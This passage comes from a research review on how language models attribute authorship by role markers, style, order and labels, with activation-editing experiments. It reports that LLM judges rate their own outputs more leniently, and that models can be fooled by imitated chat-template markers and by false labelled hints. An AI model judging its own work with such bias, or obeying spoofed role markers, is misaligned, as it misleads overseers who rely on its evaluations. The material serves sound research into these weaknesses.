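which is positive if the word is more common in user messages and negative if it is more common in tool results. Let C be the average score of the words in a message, and let r be +1 if the role word after the marker is "user" and −1 if it is "tool". In simplified form, the network computes

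z = (1 − w) · C + w · r

and answers "user" if z is positive. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the marker counts. In an ordinary conversation C and r almost always have the same sign, so w = 0, w = 1 and everything in between give the same answers. Training on such conversations gives the network little reason to prefer one value. Only a message whose style and marker disagree reveals which rule it has learned.

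The researchers trained small networks on an invented language. Most of the early training text had no markers, much like the web text that real models learn from first, and the networks learned to follow content. After training on marked conversations, they identified senders almost perfectly but still followed content when it conflicted with the marker. Further training on such conflicts taught them to follow structure instead, though they still couldn't tell genuine markers from imitations.

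The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B behaved similarly. At first, it got every question with misleading content wrong. After fine-tuning on examples of that kind, it answered every new question of that kind correctly, but it still failed every question that contained imitations of its own template's markers.

These experiments narrow the view that the text itself shows who wrote it, but they also help explain it. A model may rely on style to judge who wrote a text because its training never penalised this, and a developer can change this by training the model on different examples. One model's probe scores are therefore weak evidence about its successor.

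### Recognising one's own writing

The probes distinguish kinds of speaker, such as a user and an assistant. The text view can explain why a model treats its own patch differently from another model's only if the model can tell the two apart by their text. This is harder, since two chat models can write in very similar ways.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng started much of the research on this question with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by a person or another model. They asked each model which summary it had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 picked its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, which is called self-preference.

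To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated properties, such as length or the number of vowels, fell on the same line. The researchers say the correlation doesn't prove their causal hypothesis. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices, which alone could raise the recognition and self-preference scores, because both are averages of a model's confidence.

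Swapping the labels on the summaries gave more direct evidence. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their label. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one.

Later studies found less recognition. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on text from all ten, and their accuracy at naming the exact author was close to chance. When asked whether a text was their own, most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering "no" if each had written a tenth of the texts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result by Davidson and colleagues, in which models chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it.

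Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, studied how one small model, Llama 3 8B, recognizes its own writing. Shown a single text, the chat version distinguished its own writing from human writing with 52% to 66% accuracy, depending on the collection of texts. The base version, which had no chat training, did no better than chance. The chat version also seemed able to tell its writing from that of other models, but most of this ability disappeared when the researchers cut all texts to the same length.

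They then compared the activations for the model's own text and human text in cases the model had judged correctly. They call the direction of the average difference a self-recognition vector. Adding this vector while the model answered made the model claim texts it hadn't written, and subtracting it made the model deny its own. Adding the vector only to the words the model was reading also changed the judgment. Removing it cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model seems to use it.

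The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. The direction therefore seems to track the general style of chat assistants more than one model's individual style, and this style is distinct from a mark tied to the assistant role itself. How strongly a text activated the direction predicted whether the model would claim to have written it, but only when the chat template's role markers were present. The model could detect the style without the markers, but apparently needed them to use that information in an answer about itself.

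### Preference for familiar text

A model could also prefer its own writing without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models prefer text they find familiar, and that their own text is simply the most familiar kind. They measured familiarity by perplexity. For a text x of N tokens that follows a context c,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

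The perplexity is low when the model finds each token easy to predict.

Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, their most biased judge, so they tested their explanation on open-weight models. Most of these favored low-perplexity replies more than people did. In four of the six older models, this preference was about as strong for other models' replies as for their own.

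In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on four model families. No model judged its own text, but replies got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from other judges. Judges also gave a typical token about twice the probability when the reply came from their own family. Accounting for this familiarity shrank the family effect by 61%. The rest remained statistically significant, so familiarity as they measured it explains much of the effect but not all of it. They measured it on only the first 400 characters of each reply, which may have missed some of it.

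Models that share a taste for AI-written text can also seem to prefer their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, papers and films. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time. A model's extra preference for its own descriptions averaged only 1.9 percentage points, which chance could explain. The analysis would probably have detected an extra preference of about 3.4 points or more. But the five models are now old, and short descriptions leave little room for an individual style.

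Longer answers from newer models gave a larger effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers computed

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

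On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges ranked those same answers. The quality of the answers can't explain this gap, because both rankings are of the same answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B up to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Physicians haven't finished their own review, so it isn't clear whose rankings are closer to a doctor's.

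When the judges could see the authors' names on a subset of 200 questions, their bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. It should have grown if they favored answers because they recognized them as their own. Ansari and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Using the same standard to write and judge would have the same effect, since a model that favors thorough answers will write them and rank them highly even if it doesn't recognize them as its own. Seeing the names may also have led the judges to correct for favoritism.

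Some evidence suggests that recognition still plays a part. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the self-preference of nine open-weight judges differed clearly depending on whether they recognised an output as their own.

### Judging text with no style

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to weaken self-preference by changing the style of the answers. According to Żatuchin's survey of the literature, rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style altogether. They asked ten models to each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, then had the models rate the selections on a seven-point scale. Because the wording was fixed, a judge could recognise its own work only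 by the choice of ingredients. That choice did contain some information, since a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, as one would expect if self-preference depends on style. This analysis excluded two judges that used the same two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings. But when the researchers labelled a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of another language model, its average rating rose from about 4.5 to 4.9, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Familiarity can't explain this, because the selections were the same under both labels.

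The effect of about 0.4 points is small, and close to the maximum of half a point out of ten by which labels moved code ratings in Khullar and colleagues' study. Still, it shows that a label can create a slight preference for work presented as the model's own, as well as remove one. The medical judges may have reacted differently because they saw model names, and a model doesn't necessarily connect a name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself.

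### The same words in a different role

The view that the text itself shows who wrote it has the most trouble explaining experiments that change the role but not the wording. Khullar and colleagues moved patches into the assistant turn, and Chen and colleagues copied a false calculation out of it. The style stayed the same in every role, yet most models judged the same text differently depending on its role.

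A defender of the familiarity account could reply that perplexity depends on the context c, which includes the role marker, as well as on the words. A model's own patch may therefore have lower perplexity after an assistant header than inside a user message. Measuring the patch's perplexity in both places would test this, but even if the reply is right, the role marker causes the difference.

Edelman and colleagues devised their weighted sum to tell users from tools, not own text from foreign text, but it suggests a compromise in which a model may become lenient only when style and marker together point strongly enough to itself. This matches the results on code, since a model's own patch has the right marker only in the assistant turn, and another model's patch has the wrong style even there. A click on a link has almost no style, so the marker could be enough to lower its risk rating, as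 it did in the computer-use tests. The compromise doesn't explain the results on essays, however. Seven of ten models rated another author's essay as more harmful when it stood in their own turn, whereas a mismatch in style should at most have removed the leniency.

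## The view that order, wording and training habits explain the effects

In most experiments on roles, moving a passage to another role also changes something else, such as its place in the conversation, the message it shares with other text, or the words that introduce it. The placement view starts from this problem. In the study of self-attribution bias, for example, a patch in the user's turn shared a message with the request to rate it, while a patch in an earlier assistant turn was alone in its message. In Tsui's tests, moving an error into the assistant's turn also put it in an unfinished reply. If models respond strongly to such differences, and if training has given them habits such as accepting the latest correction, those differences and habits might explain the results without any sense of authorship.

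### When the wording changes along with the role

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, compared how six commercial models treated a fact about the user in the system prompt and in the user's own message. The fact was the user's membership of one of 50 demographic groups. The models described all 50 groups to a user from each group, and a classifier measured how negative each description was. For every described group j, the researchers computed

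Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the negativity of the description when the user belongs to group i. If a model describes centrists in the same way to everyone, this number is zero for centrists.

For five of the six models, the average was higher when the fact was in the system prompt. For GPT-4o mini, it was about the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest gap, at 0.335. It described centrists as people who help maintain inequality and exploitation when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist. When the same fact was in the user's message, the model gave a neutral account of centrists' views and typical jobs.

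The two conditions differed in wording as well as role. The user's message said only "I am" and the name of the group. The system prompt said whom the model was talking to and told it to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that follows this instruction would give a socialist a socialist's opinion of centrists, whether the instruction came in the system prompt or the user's message. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in effects came from the system role.

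Wording alone can have a very large effect. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, put a false hint, such as "The answer is (A)", before each of 500 multiple-choice questions and varied only the hint's label. GPT-5.5 answered 85% of the questions correctly without a hint. It gave the false answer 96% of the time when the hint began with "Instruction:", 80% with "Reference:", 72% with no label and 11% with "Example:". In three other models, the rates for the most and least effective labels differed by 56 to 81 percentage points. Llama 3 8B followed the hint 73% of the time without a label and 88% with the nonsense word "Zorple:".

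None of these labels names an author. They describe what the hint is for, except "Zorple", which means nothing, yet they change the model's answers much more than the authorship labels in the code-rating study changed its ratings. When an experiment changes the role and also adds a label, as Chen and colleagues did with their memory block, the whole effect can't be attributed to the role. But when Zhu and colleagues used arithmetic problems, which a model has to work through, the model almost never adopted the false answer. Labels may therefore matter less for a false calculation like 5 × 16 = 96 than for a claim that a model can simply repeat.

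### Separating position, role and label

Laddha and colleagues built WhoWins to vary position, role and label while keeping the text of each instruction fixed. It contains 1,080 scenarios in which a model gets up to five instructions and can follow only one. The instructions concern which tool to call first, where to save a file, how to format an answer, in which order to run three steps, or whether to take a certain action. The researchers tried to make the options equally reasonable, so that a model's choice would reflect an instruction's position, role or label rather than its merits. A program scores the replies without using a language model as judge.

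In one example, the task is to write the response of a web service that returns account data. The instructions differ in how to write field names:

| Source | Role | Rule for field names | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy | System | camelCase | accountId |
| Repository configuration | System (same message) | PascalCase | AccountId |
| User | User | kebab-case | account-id |
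| Configuration tool | Tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_ID |
| Saved note from an earlier session | User, with a label | snake_case | account_id |

The messages arrive in the order of the table, except that the task comes just before the saved note. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched off, called the configuration tool again and then wrote the names in capitals, following the tool result. We can't tell why from this one trial. The model may have trusted the tool role or the label "Returned by the config_read tool", or it may have followed the most recent instruction, since the second call put the same line at the end of the conversation.

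To separate these explanations, the researchers ran many versions of such conflicts on 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They tested the Qwen models with reasoning on and off, which gives 26 configurations, and scored 1,887,356 replies. The percentages below are based only on replies that followed exactly one of the competing instructions.

One experiment tests order and message boundaries by setting the user's instruction against the saved note, which also has the user role. The two instructions appear in both orders, either inside the message that contains the task or in two separate messages before it. When both were inside one message, models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. When they were in separate messages, that fell to between 23% and 63%. With reasoning off, Qwen3 14B followed the first instruction 85%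 of the time inside one message and 26% in separate messages, so splitting the message reversed which instruction it usually followed.

This is the best evidence for the placement view, because the words, labels and roles all stayed the same. Placement could also explain some earlier results. When Chen and colleagues repeated a false step inside the model's own reasoning, the repetition helped little, but a copy in a user message or a tool response often helped a lot. Those copies were in a different message as well as a different role. An experiment could separate the two by putting the extra copy in a second assistant message.

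A second experiment compares a real role with a label that describes it. The test text, which the researchers call the operator line, is an operator's policy or a repository's configuration. One version puts the line in a real system message (a developer message for gpt-oss), and the other puts the same words, including the label, in a user message. In both versions, the line comes before or after a competing instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note.

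In tasks that involve calling a tool or writing a file, the operator line, when sent first, won less often in the real system message than as labelled user text. The gap was 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations. If the system role gave an instruction extra authority, the line should have won more often in the system message.

Laddha and colleagues point out a possible reason, other than authority, for the large system-role penalty. The chat templates of all three model families write the tool definitions into the system or developer turn. The operator line therefore appears next to a list of tools in the real system message, but after that list in the labelled version. The experiment can't separate the effect of these different surroundings from the effect of the role. In formatting tasks, which offer the model no tools for the task itself, no configuration showed a clear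 drop. The penalty may therefore be another placement effect.

### Where Qwen and gpt-oss differ

The results depend heavily on the model family. Qwen 3 mostly follows the later message, the two gpt-oss models mostly follow the developer message, and Qwen 3.5 is in between.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
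| First of two instructions wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator line, always sent first, wins | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63% and 76% |
| Real role minus label, sent first, tool and file tasks | −49 to −6 points | −30 to −9 points | −14 and −11 points |
| Real role minus label, sent first, formatting tasks | −4 to +3 points | −4 to +13 points | +11 and +14 points |
| Real role minus label, sent last, all tasks | −17 to +3 points | Template doesn't allow it | +25 and +33 points |

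On Qwen 3, moving the real operator line from first to last place raised its share of wins by 20 to 48 percentage points, but even in last place it won a majority in only 3 of 10 configurations. The later of two instructions had a much smaller advantage when both came before the task than when the later one came after it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may read a line after the task as a correction to it. A model could learn this habit from ordinary conversations, in which people often ask for something and then change the details.

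The last row of the table is the hardest to explain by placement. The operator line had the same text, label and position in both versions, but on gpt-oss it won about 88% of the time as a developer message and 54% or 63% as a labelled user message. Moving the labelled user message from first to last place didn't make it win more often. OpenAI trained these models to rank developer instructions above user instructions, so the marker's effect on them is unsurprising. On Qwen 3, the real role gave little or no advantage even in last place.

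The researchers also tested how well position alone predicts conflicts between three or five instructions. They fitted a formula to the two-way conflicts and applied it to the larger ones. Leaving aside replies in which no instruction won, its form is

P(i wins) = exp(a · rᵢ + sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a · rⱼ + sⱼ).

Here rᵢ runs from 0 for the first instruction to 1 for the last, a is the weight given to position, and sᵢ is the strength of the source, such as the operator or a tool. Setting every sᵢ to zero gives a forecast from position alone. The researchers scored this forecast on a scale where 0% is a blind guess and 100% is the best possible forecast from the sources and their order. The position-only forecast scored 50% to 62% on Qwen 3, 5% to 50% on Qwen 3.5, and only 1% and 27% on the gpt-oss models. Adding source strength improved the forecast for both gpt-oss models and for 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5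 configurations, but for only 3 of 10 on Qwen 3. Position therefore explains much of Qwen 3's behavior in these conflicts but little of gpt-oss's.

Most of the instructions are single lines, which may exaggerate some of these differences. When the researchers placed them inside realistic system prompts, files and notes, the gpt-oss models followed the operator line sent first 15 to 30 percentage points less often. These models also often asked a question instead of acting. Counting those replies too, the larger model followed the operator line in 51% of conflicts and the smaller one in 35%. Differences between model families are also hard to attribute to one cause, because the families differ in training, template and the software that ran them.

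WhoWins never places a competing instruction in an assistant message, which is a more important limit for questions of authorship. The only assistant message at the start of a trial is the call to the configuration tool. The benchmark shows how much order and message boundaries can affect a model's behavior, but it doesn't test whether the model treats assistant text as its own.

### Whose information a model uses

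Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, did put competing claims in assistant messages. In their test, the user and the assistant take turns to state facts about the same objects. The user might say that the chair is green, and the assistant that it is yellow. After a few such exchanges, the user asks for the colour of the chair. A second version uses letters and numbers instead of objects and colours. The user's claim comes later in half of the conversations and the assistant's in the other half, so a preference for early or late statements cancels out. The researchers score each model by

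bias = (N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant),

where each N counts the answers that match one side. A score of +1 means that the model always repeats the user's claim, and −1 that it always repeats the assistant's.

The role view seems to predict negative scores, because a model that stands by its own statements should keep saying that the chair is yellow. Across 52 models, the researchers found no general preference for the assistant's statement. Most chat models without a reasoning stage favoured the user's, often strongly. GPT-4o gave the user's colour in 93% of cases and the assistant's in 7%. Base models and most reasoning models scored close to zero.

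A model can have a low average and still favour one side in some tests. GPT-5 gave the user's colour in 85% of cases, but chose the assistant's number slightly more often than the user's. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not describe current ones.

To find out where the preference comes from, Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B further on several kinds of data. Training on human preferences, in which a model learns to favour the replies that people rated higher, increased the bias toward the user. Training on worked-out reasoning reduced it. A few hundred steps of training on conversations like those in the test could also shift the bias in either direction. The shift carried over to debates about philosophy and public policy, and in some of them the models went from favouring the user to favouring the assistant. Their scores on tests of mathematics,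 instruction following and general knowledge barely changed.

The placement view can explain these results as trained habits. People tend to prefer replies that accept what they have said, so preference training rewards a model for using the text after the user marker. The model can learn this without representing who wrote either claim. The bias is also easy to change, which fits a habit better than a stable representation of authorship.

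The written reasoning of two models suggests another habit, favoring the most recent claim. Researchers read 100 examples from each model. QwQ 32B ended up looking for the most recent value, whoever had stated it, in 88 of them, and a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in 65. The models rarely gave the speaker's role as a reason. Because the test balances the order of the claims, a model that always takes the latest one scores zero. These models' neutral scores therefore come largely from attention to order, as the placement view predicts, although a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how it reached its answer.

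A defender of the role view could reply that a model may take a statement as its own and still give it up. The user probably knows the colour of the chair better than the model does, and the model may also defer because OpenAI's Model Spec gives user messages more authority than assistant messages. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the role view harder to test. If the view allows for a model readily dropping an assistant statement, then a model's reluctance to drop one is only weak evidence for it. Its defenders would have to specify when taking a statement as its own should affect a model's behaviour, for instance when the model judges the quality of its own work but not when it reports a fact that the user knows better.

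### Removing the assistant's earlier replies

If models rely on their earlier replies as commitments, removing those replies should change what they do next. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations, using GPT-5.2 and three smaller open-weight models. Each model received either the full conversation or one of four shortened versions. GPT-5, which was not limited to the shortened history, compared the resulting replies.

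Replacing every earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the replies in full. Keeping only the last exchange worked about as well in many cases. When the researchers kept all the user's messages but replaced every assistant reply with a placeholder, quality fell modestly, and the new replies stayed on topic about as often as before. Deleting the whole history did much more damage. One reason for the small losses is that 36.4% of later user messages could be understood without the earlier conversation.

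Earlier replies sometimes made later ones worse. In one conversation, a user received code for plotting data with UMAP, then asked for a different method, t-SNE. When the earlier reply was in its context, the model introduced a bug by copying a setting that suited UMAP into the new code, but without that reply it wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, and a language model they used as a judge found it in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies.

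In the main tests, the earlier replies came from the original chat logs, so the tested models were reading someone else's text. The effect may therefore not be loyalty to their own words, since a model might copy a faulty setting from any draft it sees. To check whether the length of the history was to blame, the researchers took 96 replies affected by the three most common types of pollution and replaced the earlier assistant text with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared. This rules out length but provides little evidence about authorship, because the replacement also removed the mistakes that the model could have copied. A more informative test would be to move the faulty reply into a user message and see whether the model still copies it.

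One of GPT-5.2's answers to the unrelated text does fit the role view, because it refers to text under the assistant marker as the model's own. The answer included an apology that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although the researchers had inserted those replies. A single remark like this is weak evidence, since it's also the natural way to talk about text in that position.

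*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) adds evidence that a text can mislead a model that is examining a conversation rather than continuing it. The researchers used a separate analyser to read a conversation and work out what the user wanted. When the analyser could see the assistant's replies, the final answers on mathematics and coding tasks were worse than with no analysis. Telling it to consider only the user's requirements didn't solve the problem, so the researchers hid the replies from it. The analyser had made no earlier statements to stay consistent with, which suggests that commitment isn't necessary for the effect. However, GPT-5-mini normally served as both assistant and analyser, so the familiar style of the replies may have contributed.

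In the same study's test of customer support with tools, removing the assistant's turns reduced every model's success rate to 0%, because it also removed the record of the tool calls and their results. A model that loses its earlier replies may therefore do worse because it has lost information, whether or not it treats those replies as its own.

### Effects that remain with order and wording fixed

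Supporters of the role view can accept most of this evidence. Order, message boundaries and labels have large effects, and researchers who don't control for them can mistake these effects for effects of the role. But supporters of the placement view still have to explain effects that remain after such controls.

The late developer message on gpt-oss is one such effect. The user bias in chat models is another, because the order was balanced and both sides made the same kinds of claims. In both cases, changing the marker changed the model's behaviour. Under the placement view, this could be a training habit, and for gpt-oss it almost certainly is. The marker then matters under both views, and the remaining question is whether the model uses it to identify an author or has only learned to treat text after different markers differently.

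The latitude experiment doesn't settle this either. Gemma 3 12B stopped sticking to its visible answer when the user attributed that answer to another model. But the attribution also changed the wording of the user's message, and the results with "Instruction:" and "Example:" show that a few words can have a large effect.

The code ratings are harder to explain by placement. Order and message boundaries were the same for every patch in an earlier assistant message, yet models rated their own patches much more leniently than other models' patches. A habit tied to the assistant marker or the message's position should have affected both kinds of patch equally.

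## Whether models carry an internal mark for their own role

A model's ratings and answers show how it responds to assistant-role text, but different internal processes could produce the same behaviour. In open-weight models, researchers can examine the internal states directly. If a model takes the assistant turn to be its own, moving a text there should change those states in a way that moving it to other roles does not. If the model judges who wrote a text by style and content, the same words should produce much the same states in every role. Under the placement view, the states may differ between roles, but there is no reason to expect the assistant role to stand out from the rest.

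Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for an internal mark of the model's own role in 25 open-weight chat models from 14 developers. They use "functional self" to mean only a model's capacity to tell information that belongs to its own role from information that comes from elsewhere, and they make no claim about whether a model experiences anything. They distinguish two levels of this capacity. The self-index is a difference in internal states between assistant-role text and the same text in other roles. Self-reference is the model's ability to recognise assistant-role text as its own when a question calls for it.

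The two levels come from biology. A singing cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps, but very few animals recognise themselves in a mirror. The comparison is imperfect because the cricket really made the chirps, while the researchers wrote all the texts in this study. The self-index therefore marks whatever text is in the assistant role, whoever wrote it.

### One text in three roles

The test uses 150 short, neutral texts, such as a description of a ledger page with three numbered entries. None contains "I", "you", a role name or an instruction. Li and colleagues placed each text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, using each model's own chat template, and followed it with the same user message every time. Because the words never change, any difference in the model's states must come from how the template marks the message.

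They describe the internal state of a token as

h = c + 1[r = assistant] · u + ε.

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, and c is the part that depends on the content. The term 1[r = assistant] is 1 if the role r is assistant and 0 otherwise, so the offset u appears only in the assistant version. The term ε covers everything else, including any difference between the user and system roles. If u is large compared with ε, the user and system versions of a text are close together and the assistant version is farther from both.

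The first of three measures, geometry, checks for this pattern. With D for the distance between two versions of the same text, it computes

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2),

where A, U and S stand for assistant, user and system. Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from each. Then R_A is 0.2, while the corresponding ratios for the user and system roles are both about 1.7. A layer carries the self-index if the assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three in at least 80% of the texts held back for testing. A model counts as having a self-index if this happens at some layer beyond the first third, either on the text itself or at the point where the model starts its answer.

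By this criterion, 13 of the 25 models have a self-index. In Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba, the assistant version is distinct at all 64 layers.

The second measure is next-token divergence. While reading the text, the model keeps predicting the next token, and the researchers compared these predictions between roles using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)),

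which is zero when two predictions P and Q are identical. They divided the divergence between the assistant version and the others by the divergence between the user and system versions. The median ratio was 5.1 in models that recognise their own messages, 1.3 in models with only the self-index, and 0.46 in models with neither.

The third measure is whether the difference lasts through the message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others was as large in the last third of the text as in the first, while the difference between the user and system versions shrank by half. For comparison, the researchers changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school", and the resulting difference shrank to 39% of its initial size.

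The three measures broadly agree, but they aren't independent, because they all measure the same difference between internal states. For small differences δ at the last layer, the divergence is approximately ½ · δᵀFδ, where F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the state. A larger distance therefore usually means a larger divergence. The measured correlation of 0.94 between distance and divergence confirms this relation but adds little evidence that the mark exists.

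### Asking the model who wrote the message

To test self-reference, the researchers asked each model who wrote the message before the question and offered three answers: "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system. Qwen3.8-27B, answering without reasoning, chose "you" with probability 0.77 for assistant-role text and at most 0.07 for other text. A model passed if it chose "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant-role text than for text in either other role. Seven models passed, some narrowly.

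| Model | "You" for assistant-role text | "You" for user or system text, at most |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

All seven have the self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be

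C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) ≈ 0.004,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. Part of the result is unavoidable, because a model can't give different answers about identical words unless its internal states differ somewhere. But the criterion requires more than some difference. A model could in principle recognise assistant-role text even though its system version stood further apart, and none of the 25 did.

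Six models have the self-index but failed the authorship question. GLM-4.6V-Flash has it at all 40 layers, yet without reasoning it answered "you" for 55% of assistant-role texts and 54% of the others. Microsoft's phi-4 has it at 35 of 40 layers and almost never answered "you". Chen, Su and colleagues also tested phi-4 with false calculations, and it rejected a false step far more often when a copy of the step appeared in a calculator's response. A model can therefore treat text differently by role even if it can't identify its own text when asked.

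The answer "you" is also an imperfect measure of what a model represents. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight small open-weight models questions about themselves, with and without their chat templates. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 53% of answers with the template and 36% without it, while claims to feel something rose from 1% with the template to 15% without it. In three of the models, adding a single direction to the activations restored the disclaimers without the template. How a model talks about itself depends partly on formatting, and a model might avoid or prefer the answer "you" for similar reasons.

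An easier task can also give a very different result. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), every model correctly identified all the words it had generated, but those words were still in the same turn, so the model only had to look back at them.

### Removing and installing the mark

A difference in internal states may have no effect on what a model does. Li and colleagues therefore edited the self-index in six of the seven models that had passed, to test whether the models use it. They tested Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning, for a total of seven configurations.

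At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differ most. They then replaced a state x by

x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ,

where y is the state of the same token when the text is in the other role, and the columns of B are the eight directions. The edit gives x the values of y along these directions and leaves the rest of x unchanged. In a removal, assistant-role text receives the values of the user version. In an installation, user text receives the values of the assistant version.

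After removal, the rate of "you" for assistant-role text fell to 7% or less in every configuration. Installation made models attribute user messages to themselves more often, closing 60% of the gap between the rates for user and assistant text in gpt-oss-20b but only 9% in GLM-5.3-Flash. Editing 64 directions instead of eight strengthened the effect in every case.

Edits along random directions usually had little effect. But in MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, removing the first random direction tested closed 36% of the gap, and in EXAONE-4.0.1-32B it closed 21%. Both models had small gaps, so the evidence from the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models is much stronger.

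The researchers also asked two questions unrelated to who wrote the message. They asked for the last number in the message and for the product of two unrelated two-digit numbers. Every configuration answered at least 93% of these correctly in both roles and after both edits, so the edits didn't simply damage the model's ability to read or calculate. The role changed whom the model named as the writer, but it barely affected how well the model used the message. Similarly, when Chen, Su and colleagues moved a false step into another role, the models' final answers hardly changed.

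The self-recognition vector that Ackerman and Panickssery removed from Llama 3 8B mostly followed the general style of chat assistants. In the newer experiment, both versions of a text have the same words, so the edit can't work by removing a style.

### A game that never asks who wrote what

A model might use the mark only to answer direct questions about authorship. To test whether it does, the researchers designed a number-guessing game. The system message explains that a setter chooses a secret number and a guesser tries to find it. A later message, in either the assistant or the user role, announces something like "I'll be the setter". The model should then reply "Go ahead" if it is the setter and make a guess if the user is. To choose correctly, it must work out whom "I" refers to, which depends on the role of the announcement.

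MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B failed a preliminary check because they acted as the setter almost regardless of who had made the announcement. The other five configurations always took the right role. The table shows how the edits changed the share of games in which these five acted as the setter. The second version of the rules adds a sentence telling the model to answer any question that isn't a move in the game. The researchers report no edits for gpt-oss-120b under the first version, where it failed a control question.

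| Configuration | Removal, first / second rules | Installation, first / second rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 / 0 points | +5 / +25 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 / −4 points | 0 / 0 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 / −36 points | +56 / +72 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | not reported / −100 points | not reported / +20 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 / 0 points | +52 / +66 points |

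At least one edit worked in each of the nine combinations of configuration and rules, and no edit moved a model in the wrong direction. In gpt-oss-20b, both edits had large effects under both versions of the rules. This is good evidence that the model uses the mark for more than identifying who wrote a message.

However, the effects on the game and on the direct question don't always match. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removal eliminated the answer "you" but didn't change the model's role in any game. In GLM-5.3-Flash, installation barely affected the direct question but often turned a guesser into a setter. This may be because the edits didn't change the message header. The word "assistant" was still there, and a model may rely on the header more for one task than for the other.

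### What the template adds to an assistant message

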